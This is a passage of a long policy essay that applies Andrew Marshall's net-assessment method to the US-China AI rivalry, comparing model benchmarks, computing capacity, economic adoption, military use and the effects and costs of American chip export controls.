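Silverstein mainly accused Marshall of providing intellectual support for whatever the defence industry wanted to sell. He quoted an unnamed former Pentagon official to this effect and cited Marshall's enthusiasm for missile defence. He also described a 1997 campaign against Defense Secretary William Cohen's proposal to downgrade the office. Jim Roche, a former Marshall aide then at the defence company Northrop Grumman, led the campaign by defence executives and members of Congress, and Cohen backed down. The campaign is good evidence that the industry valued the office, but it doesn't show that the office's assessments were wrong.

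Some of Silverstein's claims are exaggerated. He wrote that Marshall and his RAND colleagues "devised" the missile gap while advising John F. Kennedy in 1960, but government estimators had been forecasting a large Soviet missile force since 1957. Desch makes the more careful criticism that Marshall should have known from intelligence he had seen that the gap was a myth, but worked for Kennedy's campaign anyway.

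By 2012 the Washington Post was repeating an old joke that the Office of Net Assessment should be called the "Office of Threat Inflation". The Washington Examiner's *Hear No Evil* replied that nobody who knew Marshall's work would call him an alarmist. Krepinevich recalls that Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom and to inform their superiors instead of pleasing them. Krepinevich and Watts also credit him with challenging worst-case estimates of the Warsaw Pact. This fits Desch's report that Soviet émigrés described deep ethnic divisions in the Red Army in interviews the office sponsored.

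In 2020, Mahnken published a collection of essays supporting the method. Hoffman found the case persuasive in his review, *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, but wanted more historical examples and suspected that secrecy had kept them out. Marshall wrote the book's foreword, and the deputy director of his office wrote the last chapter. Mahnken's think tank is the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. Desch reported that when Krepinevich and Watts worked there, it received almost $3 million a year from Marshall's office, about 40 percent of its budget.

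An accurate assessment also has to reach someone who will use it. Skypek (2007), in *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, used interviews with former senior officials and concluded that the office had the most influence under Rumsfeld and Harold Brown and the least under Weinberger and Cohen. So Weinberger, the defense secretary who did the most to promote competitive strategies, was among those who made the least use of the office that had developed them. Even a reassuring assessment might have had little effect on policy during the build-up of the 1980s.

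### Assuming a rivalry

Desch thinks Marshall's assumption of an endless competition with the Soviet Union led him to ignore the implications of his own research. If Soviet bureaucracies were building weapons for internal reasons, those weapons were weak evidence of hostile intentions. If the Soviet economy was in deep trouble, it is hard to see why the United States had to prepare so urgently for an endless contest.

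Marshall could have answered that weapons are dangerous whatever the reason for building them, and that nobody could be sure when the Soviet economy would fail. His 1973 guidelines also began with the question of whether the United States had a problem at all, so an assessor was free to answer no. His office's assessment of the northern fleet shows that it could recognise a defensive policy.

An assessor can find that a rival is defensive in one area without asking whether the rivalry itself is necessary. To answer that question, the assessor would need to include a scenario in which the two countries stop competing, and decide beforehand what would count as evidence for it. For example, the rival might pass up an easy chance to gain an advantage, or keep its forces small after the other side reduced its own. The assessor would also have to ask how much of the rival's behaviour was a response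 to American policy.

Some of the office's critics worried that by preparing for a Chinese threat, the United States would encourage China to become one. In 2011 Marshall told Shore that he did not expect relations with China to become as bad as they had been with the Soviet Union, and he thought water shortages and an ageing population would slow China's growth. But Shore reports that Marshall thought it best to regard China as a future competitor because the Chinese military regarded the United States as one. Chinese planners could make the same argument about the United States, giving each side a reason to continue the rivalry even if neither wanted it.

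## Making a net assessment of a rival's AI program

Marshall's first question in 1973, whether the United States has a problem at all, also applies to Chinese artificial intelligence. Officials who ask it are usually given an estimate of the gap in months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps its trained parameters private and sells access.

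This figure describes only part of the rivalry. People who say that China is catching up in AI often merge three balances: the quality of each country's frontier models (the most capable at a given time), the use of AI across each economy, and its use by each country's armed forces. China could be a few months behind in model quality, ahead in economic use and far behind in military use.

### The best models

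To judge the first balance, an assessor needs to know what each side's best models can do and what resources each side has to build the next ones. Test scores can change with a single release, but computing capacity changes more slowly, so it is a better guide to the next few years.

Computing capacity is also the main constraint on China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as its American competitor Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch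 up, partly because of American export controls.

Counting data centres can mislead an analyst much as counting Soviet divisions did. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones, but those in the north zone have so few cooling towers that they probably contain no powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye left the north zone out of their estimate and used the cooling equipment on four other buildings to estimate how much power the computers there could draw.

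An estimated 113,000 Huawei chips were running on the Horinger campus. Their combined computing power was roughly that of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, although the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. One of Nvidia's newer chips is about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, so about 32,000 of them would match the campus. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity.

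China has an advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the US. Huawei's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. Cheap and plentiful power partly makes up for this, but it does not help Huawei manufacture more chips.

China's models are only months behind American ones, which is surprising if China has about a seventh of the American computing capacity. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. If this is right, Chinese developers may stay close behind but find it harder to take the lead, and the gap will depend partly on how well American companies protect their models.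 However, the committee was arguing for countermeasures, and following usually takes fewer resources than leading, even without extraction.

The trend is harder to establish than the current gap. In Raschka's data, the American company Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. The Chinese models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 130, 95 and 64 days behind at release. However, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1, which was further behind than Llama in Raschka's data. It also finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

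These studies compare open models with closed ones, which only sometimes amounts to comparing China with the United States. SemiAnalysis considers another Meta model, Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure. China was therefore about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models, while trailing in models overall.

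A lag measured in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. If American models gain 2 points a month on some test and Chinese models are four months behind, the gap is 8 points. If both sides then improve twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 16 points.

### Use across the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology through an economy does more for a country's power than inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this partly to the many American engineers and factories able to use new machine tools. In the 1980s, Japan led in several electronics industries, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it didn't partly because Americans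 used computers more widely. He thinks observers overrate China because it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

A few historical cases cannot prove Ding's argument, because each has other explanations. Japan's economy, for example, also suffered when its property and share prices collapsed around 1990. The changes Ding studied took decades, whereas companies can start using a new AI model within days. A capable model may also reduce the need for skilled people to put it to use. And an army or intelligence service can benefit from a technology that the rest of the country hardly uses. Still, Ding gives an assessor good reason to consider more than a rival's best model.

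To measure this balance, an assessor would want to know what share of firms use AI for regular work, which tasks they give it, how much time or money they save, and how much computing capacity is available to run trained models. The amount of text that models process is easier to measure, but a company can run a model constantly and gain little from it.

The House Homeland Security Committee found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to their low cost, adaptability, and near-frontier performance. It also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. The committee published these findings in November, shortly before Amazon released Ergo's weights.

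Chinese models are not always cheaper than American ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that runs the model on its own computers may pay less, depending on what the computers cost.

When an American firm uses a Chinese model, either country could gain. By Ding's reasoning, it is mainly the United States, because its economy becomes more productive. The committee worries about dependence. It compares the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked, and that later cost billions of dollars to remove. Both could be right, so an assessor would count ordinary office use separately from use in power grids, hospitals or government networks, where a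 hidden flaw could do much more harm.

Computing capacity limits China here too. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Releasing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Moonshot can therefore spread its models well beyond what Chinese chips could support, but it may earn less from their users.

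Revenue partly determines how long Chinese developers can continue. Z.ai, another Beijing company that makes open-weight models, had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). That figure had doubled every year since 2022, and by mid-July 2026 investors valued the company at about $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. A fall in share prices or a loss of state support could hurt it badly. American developers also depend on investors, so an assessor should compare how long each side could keep spending if money became harder to raise.

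Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. It predicts that businesses will increasingly use them for repetitive tasks, and identifies one area in which closed developers could pull ahead, possibly by training on user feedback. If so, wide use of a closed model would also help its developer improve the next one, and the first two balances would affect each other.

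### Military use

The third balance depends less on the best available model than on the systems that military units have. The assessor would ask which tasks AI performs, how often it fails, whether soldiers have trained with it, and whether it still works after an enemy jams communications or attacks a data centre. Marshall's team asked similar questions about tank repairs.

A difference in how long each side takes to put a new model into service could easily outweigh a lead of a few months. If an American model appears three months before an equally good Chinese one, but American units need 18 months to approve and install theirs and Chinese units need only 12, the Chinese units will have theirs three months earlier. These delays are invented, but an official would learn more about military use from the real ones than from a more precise test score.

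American forces have to satisfy rules on responsible use and make new systems work with old networks. Chinese forces have access to fewer advanced chips, and their commanders have had no major war since 1979 in which to learn which systems to trust. Nobody can tell from these constraints which side is moving faster.

Public evidence on military use is thin. The Cipher Brief quotes an American intelligence document that calls China "the most capable competitor in this field" and warns that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts. The House committee devotes an annex to Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. A link between a company and a military unit is worth investigating, but the unit may make little use of the company's best model.

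Hacking is partly an exception, because an attacker can start using a downloaded model almost immediately, and a model well behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### What governments have assessed

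In July 2025, four months after Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, the Trump administration published a plan for AI. Breaking Defense reported that the plan gave the Pentagon the lead in assessing adversaries' progress, and that the Pentagon would work with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep joint assessments of AI adoption up to date. Other agencies were to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that mattered to national security.

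Regular comparisons of adoption would fill part of the gap in evidence on military use. But the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which settles Marshall's first question before anyone has made an assessment. An analyst who found that the United States could safely let China lead in some area would contradict the plan's stated aim.

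A year later, most of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen some progress, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, though much of the work on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports was still under way. A count of recommendations does not show whether officials used any comparison of AI adoption to make a decision.

The most detailed official comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026 it published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

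CAISI then used a statistical method to combine the results of many tests, estimating how hard each task is and how able each model is. On the resulting scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9 percent chance. Analysts could compare these scores to find the earlier American model that GLM-5.2 most resembled.

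In general ability it resembled GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In cybersecurity it resembled Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. The size of the gap varied greatly from test to test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
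| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

All three models scored nearly the maximum on the mathematics test, so it could no longer separate them. An official who saw only those results might conclude that the two countries were level. On PortBench, which CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as the American models.

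CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users cannot do this, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The two countries' models may therefore differ less in what a criminal could do with them than in their full ability.

The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

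The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Three days earlier, Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) had reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

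CAISI's work corresponds to one early step of a net assessment, the comparison of what each side's weapons can do. It is much better than counting models but does not cover computing capacity, adoption or military use. The House committee looked at a wider range of questions but went beyond diagnosis by adding five sets of recommendations.

### How Chinese developers describe their position

Chinese developers usually rate their models more highly than outside testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Willison reports that Moonshot's own tests put Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The outside testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Astra. Moonshot's rating was closer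 to the outside result than Z.ai's was.

Some developers are more modest. The Cipher Brief reports estimates that Chinese open models trail by three to six months, citing DeepSeek's own statement at the release of its V4 model. Huawei's public plans also indicate where it sees its weaknesses. Somala and Bye describe how Huawei intends to put more computing power into each chip, connect many more chips into one system, and improve the software that determines how much of that hardware users can exploit. A company whose individual chips cannot match its rival's has good reason to concentrate on connecting them.

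China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) adds that Moonshot deliberately limited the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. China Daily is a state newspaper and may have wanted to reassure foreign readers. If its account is accurate, a low score on hacking tests would partly reflect Moonshot's choice and be a poor guide to what Chinese developers could build.

These statements need the same caution as Soviet military writings. A company may have reason to overstate its strength to sell shares or subscriptions, or to understate it if it fears new export controls. None of these companies speaks for the Chinese leadership or military. To avoid mirror-imaging, an assessor would have to find out whether officials in Beijing care most about having the best model, spreading good ones widely, or reducing their dependence on foreign chips. The House committee believes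 spreading open models is a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Chinese companies also have a commercial motive for releasing open models, since they lack the computers to serve all their customers themselves.

### One set of facts, two readings

By late 2026 an official in Washington could cite two recent estimates of the gap in models. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December the highest score of any open-weight model was 337, held by Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368.

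In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had since reached 171. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

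The estimates that put China three months behind in general and twice as far behind in hacking are not directly comparable, because they concern different models from different companies and the cybersecurity comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI tested a single model in both areas and found the smaller gap in cybersecurity. General estimates also vary. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026.

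Raschka's number also depends on the day it is calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and fell another day behind with each day that passed without a better open model. If a developer released a new model every 100 days and was always 64 days behind at release, its lag would rise from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114. An official could therefore support either an alarmed or a complacent view by choosing which day's figure to quote.

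A worst-case planner and a net assessor could use these facts as follows.

| | Worst-case reading | Net assessment |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | China was 64 days behind in November and may be level already. | The best Chinese open-weight models are about two to four months behind on public measures, and probably further behind on private tests. |
| Cybersecurity | The next Chinese model could close the gap, and Moonshot could remove the limits on its own. | The last good estimate is six to seven months. Models at that level can already attack software that users have not updated, so defences need work whatever the gap. |
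| Unreleased models | Chinese developers are hiding their best ones. | Developers on both sides have models they have not released. These could make the real gap wider or narrower. |
| Computing capacity | China has the electricity to expand very quickly. | China has about a seventh of the American capacity, and a shortage of good chips will probably hold it back for several years. |
| Adoption | Beijing could exploit Chinese models throughout the American economy. | Use is wide but hard to track. Ordinary firms benefit from it, while critical systems need checking first. |
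| Military use | The Chinese military gets every new model at once. | The public evidence is too thin to judge who is ahead. |

Nobody can disprove any single entry in the worst-case column, but planning on all six at once is a problem. If each had a 50 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be under 2 percent. They are probably related, so the chance would be higher, but a planner who never estimates it cannot tell which danger to spend money on.

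A net assessor answering Marshall's four questions would conclude that the United States has a problem, though the answer differs between the three balances. The United States leads in models, but the lead is short and has narrowed on some measures since 2025. Its advantage in computing capacity remains large. The clearest problem is that capable Chinese models are spreading through the American economy faster than officials can track them. The assessor should also say what would change this view, such as a Chinese model that led on private tests at its release, or Chinese chip production growing much faster than Nvidia's for two years.

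Neither the three-month estimate nor the six-to-seven-month estimate covers computing capacity, adoption or unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

actual lag = public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If the American developer had its model for 90 days before releasing it and Moonshot had its own for 30, the actual lag was 124 days (64 + 90 − 30). If the delays were reversed, it was 4 days. Outsiders can see short delays. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google gave some partners its Gemini 4 Argon model 13 days before the public got it, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights. It is much harder to find out how long the companies had used these models internally.

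### Speed, secrecy and sudden breakthroughs

AI models change within months, so a ranking of them can be outdated before an official reads it. Power stations, chip factories and military habits change more slowly, so a method for comparing rivals over decades can still apply to them. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, and Somala and Bye look as far ahead as 2030. An assessor could update the test scores every month and review the slower parts once or twice a year.

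The speed of change in AI shortens the useful range of a forecast. Marshall doubted that anyone could effectively forecast Soviet forces more than four or five years ahead. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it would be 16 times as large after three years, and a small error in the rate would make a twenty-year projection meaningless. Net assessment's attention to institutions and constraints is the part most likely to remain useful for AI, and its twenty-year horizon the least.

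A second objection is that the most important models may be secret. Soviet missiles posed the same difficulty, because American analysts could count them from satellites but could not see how accurate they were. Analysts can now estimate China's computing capacity from cooling towers and chip sales. This lets them put an upper limit on how many large models China could be training and running in secret, but it does not reveal a clever new training method.

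The American government could at least ask American companies about their delay, which is one of the two unknown delays in the formula above. The companies might be as reluctant to answer as the armed services sometimes were with Marshall's office. An assessor can give a range for the Chinese delay and explain how the conclusion would change at each end of it.

A single breakthrough is harder to deal with. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovered a method that made every chip ten times as useful for training. With a seventh of the American computing capacity, China could do about 1.4 times as much training as the United States, until American developers learned the method. If the Americans discovered it first, their advantage would rise from 7 times to 70 times. Computing capacity therefore still matters after a breakthrough, because it affects how much each side can do with the new method.

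This reply depends on the other side having time to copy. If a breakthrough let AI systems improve their successors quickly, the first country to have it might extend its lead faster than the other could follow, and a few months could matter more than all the slower trends. A net assessor can include this as a scenario, estimate its probability and look for early signs, such as a sudden fall in the computing power a Chinese developer needs for each new model. The probability would be largely a guess, because past trends give little guidance about such an event. But an assessor who left the scenario out for that reason would risk understating the danger, which is the opposite of the worst-case planner's mistake.

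## Applying competitive strategies to AI

If a shortage of good chips is China's main weakness in AI, an obvious way to compete is to prolong the shortage. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls fit Marshall's idea of a competitive strategy because they set a lasting American strength against a lasting Chinese weakness. China has had four years to respond to the controls.

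### Moves and responses

China wanted its own chip industry long before U.S. export controls. In 2014 its government set out to build a world-leading one by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). American companies profited at first, and their sales of chipmaking machines to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. But from 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands not to let SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

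In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips to China. Nvidia slowed the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to bring them under the legal limit and sold the modified chips there as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later the United States restricted these chips too, and Nvidia released the H20, which had much less raw computing power but fast memory, so it was poor for training large models but good for running them.

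In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data, and blacklisted 140 more companies. China generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. From spring 2025 the two countries imposed restrictions on each other much faster.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
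| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Warns that using Huawei's AI chips breaks American rules; restricts chip-design software | Holds back licences for rare earths and magnets |
| July–August 2025 | Lifts the software restriction; allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Resumes magnet licences; discourages companies from buying the H20 |
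| October–November 2025 | Reaches a trade truce with China | Widens its rare earth controls, then suspends the new ones for a year |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows licences for the more powerful H200 | Steers companies away from using it at home |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries | Threatens countermeasures, but extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

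Not every Chinese move in the table was a response to chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* places the first rare earth controls in the middle of a tariff war, shortly before Washington restricted the H20. The connection was closer in May, when the American warning about Huawei's chips prompted Beijing to hold back licences, threatening production lines around the world. Beijing was responding in an area where China was far stronger than the United States. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

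Chinese buyers did not readily return when Washington eased its restrictions. Energy Daily notes that Beijing reportedly barred companies from buying the H20. The H200 then faced contradictory conditions: American licences required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad, according to the newsletter AI Central. By April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Sales of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, did reach $2.4 billion in the third quarter, but on 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

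The latest American move closed a gap that had for years let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in foreign data centres when they could not buy them. Since 19 November 2026, exporters and data centres have needed a licence if a site, or linked group of sites, gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in a technical unit, works out at roughly 750 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

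### What the controls changed

The controls did slow Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so the gap in computing power is twenty-fivefold. These figures overstate what Chinese industry can make on its own, because Huawei has relied heavily on parts it stockpiled or smuggled. A shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

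SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because each processor also needs memory. If both are right, the controls on memory and on the machines that make it now matter more than the better-known controls on finished chips.

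How far behind China would be without any controls is a matter of judgement. AI Frontiers argues that with ASML's best machines, SMIC would probably have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. That assumes SMIC would have learned to use the machines well and that the government would have paid for many more of them. Both assumptions are plausible, but some of the present gap would probably have existed even without controls.

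The controls hurt Chinese models much less than Chinese chips. In July 2025 AI Frontiers concluded that they had not seriously slowed improvements in the models' quality, although Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had complained that he was short of chips, not money. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find ways to train models with less computing power, and that they then published many of these methods. Developers everywhere want cheaper training, so the controls cannot be the only reason for this work.

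Running the models for customers was harder. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Like Moonshot, it could ease the shortage by releasing its weights. But press reports at about the same time suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were unused, many of them in badly run state data centres. Poor management may have wasted much of China's existing capacity.

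### What each side paid

The cost-exchange ratio divides the rival's extra spending by the cost of one's own move. It is an awkward test of the controls because their main purpose was to deny China computing power, and they could do that even if they cost the United States more than China. A rough calculation is still possible for one year.

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. Epoch AI's figures, which rest on an assumed price for Huawei's chip, imply that Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. Without export controls, Chinese companies could therefore have bought the same computing power from Nvidia for about $3.5 billion. If they would have done so, the controls make them pay about $8.5 billion more, which is 2.4 times the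 $3.5 billion in sales that Nvidia loses.

But they might have spent the whole $12 billion on Nvidia's chips instead. In that case, Nvidia loses $12 billion in sales and China loses computing power worth $8.5 billion, a ratio of 0.7. If half of the switch to Huawei would have happened anyway, both sides' losses halve and the ratio stays the same, so the ratio can be good even when the effect is small. Epoch AI thinks the two companies' chips may offer equal value for tasks limited by memory speed, which would leave China with almost no extra cost on those tasks.

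The calculation is also incomplete. Nvidia put the cost of the April 2025 restrictions at $5.5 billion, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, but its lost sales overstate the American loss if it could sell the same chips to other buyers. American sales of chipmaking machines to China had fallen to $4.2 billion by 2024, though much of the drop came in 2022, when the October rules were in force for less than three months. Nobody has a good total for what the rare earth controls cost American manufacturers.

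The Chinese government set up a $47 billion state chip fund in 2024, but this spending may not leave China poorer the way spending on defences would. A Soviet missile battery in Siberia had no other use, whereas a Chinese memory factory can supply phones and cars and may one day compete for foreign customers.

China's government would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips without the export controls, as it had since 2014, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia held about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls. Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, cites a projection that Nvidia's share will be 8 percent in 2026. The Next Web cites another that gives Huawei alone 62 percent, while CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains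 Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites one of 50 percent for all Chinese chipmakers together. Even 50 percent would be a large change.

They probably hardened the government's resolve as well. The best evidence is that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when its own developers were short of chips and preferred Nvidia's software. If Beijing had wanted only cheap computing power, it would have let them buy the chips.

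### Whether to keep the controls

Supporters can point out that time has so far favoured the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei's production will grow from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, but still finds that Huawei's total computing power will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia is improving faster. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, adds that developers with more computing power can run more experiments and train larger models. On this view, computing power is the one thing Chinese engineers cannot supply for themselves, and selling China Nvidia's H200 chip would provide it.

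The case against the controls is that they used up leverage the United States can't easily recover. Washington had that leverage when almost every Chinese developer depended on Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned in September 2025 that American restrictions and Chinese policy would together build up China's chip industry, which he said was only "nanoseconds behind us." Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips, and Epoch AI's figures do not support his claim that the gap was so small. But his warning about a protected home market was reasonable, since Huawei now has one.

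Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the most important advances in AI come before about 2030, it may be worth losing the Chinese market for good to keep China short of computing power until then. If the benefits arrive slowly, as AI spreads through the economy over decades, a self-sufficient Chinese industry could be the worse outcome. An official cannot choose between these positions without some view of how fast AI will develop.

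In 2025, the Trump administration tried a compromise that let Nvidia sell better chips to China as Huawei's improved. Rhodium Group objected that if better Chinese chips lead Washington to relax its rules, Beijing has one more reason to invest in them.

### How the AI rivalry differs from the Cold War

China has many ways to hurt American factories by withholding exports, whereas the Soviet Union had few. China still requires export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. An American planner therefore has to consider how China might respond in mining as well as in chips, because a strategy that seems to do the United States little harm in one industry may do it much more harm overall.

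Private companies also make many of the moves in the chip contest, so neither country's leaders fully control what their side does. In the bomber competition, the Pentagon decided which bombers to build and Moscow decided how to defend against them. Nvidia, by contrast, twice designed chips to fit just under the American limits, which partly undid its own government's move, and in November 2026 it stopped sales that the government had approved.

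Models are also far easier to copy than weapons. Anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can copy them at once, whereas a spy who stole the plans of a bomber still needed factories to build it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026. Hardware controls are easier to justify because equipment such as lithography machines cannot be sent over the internet.

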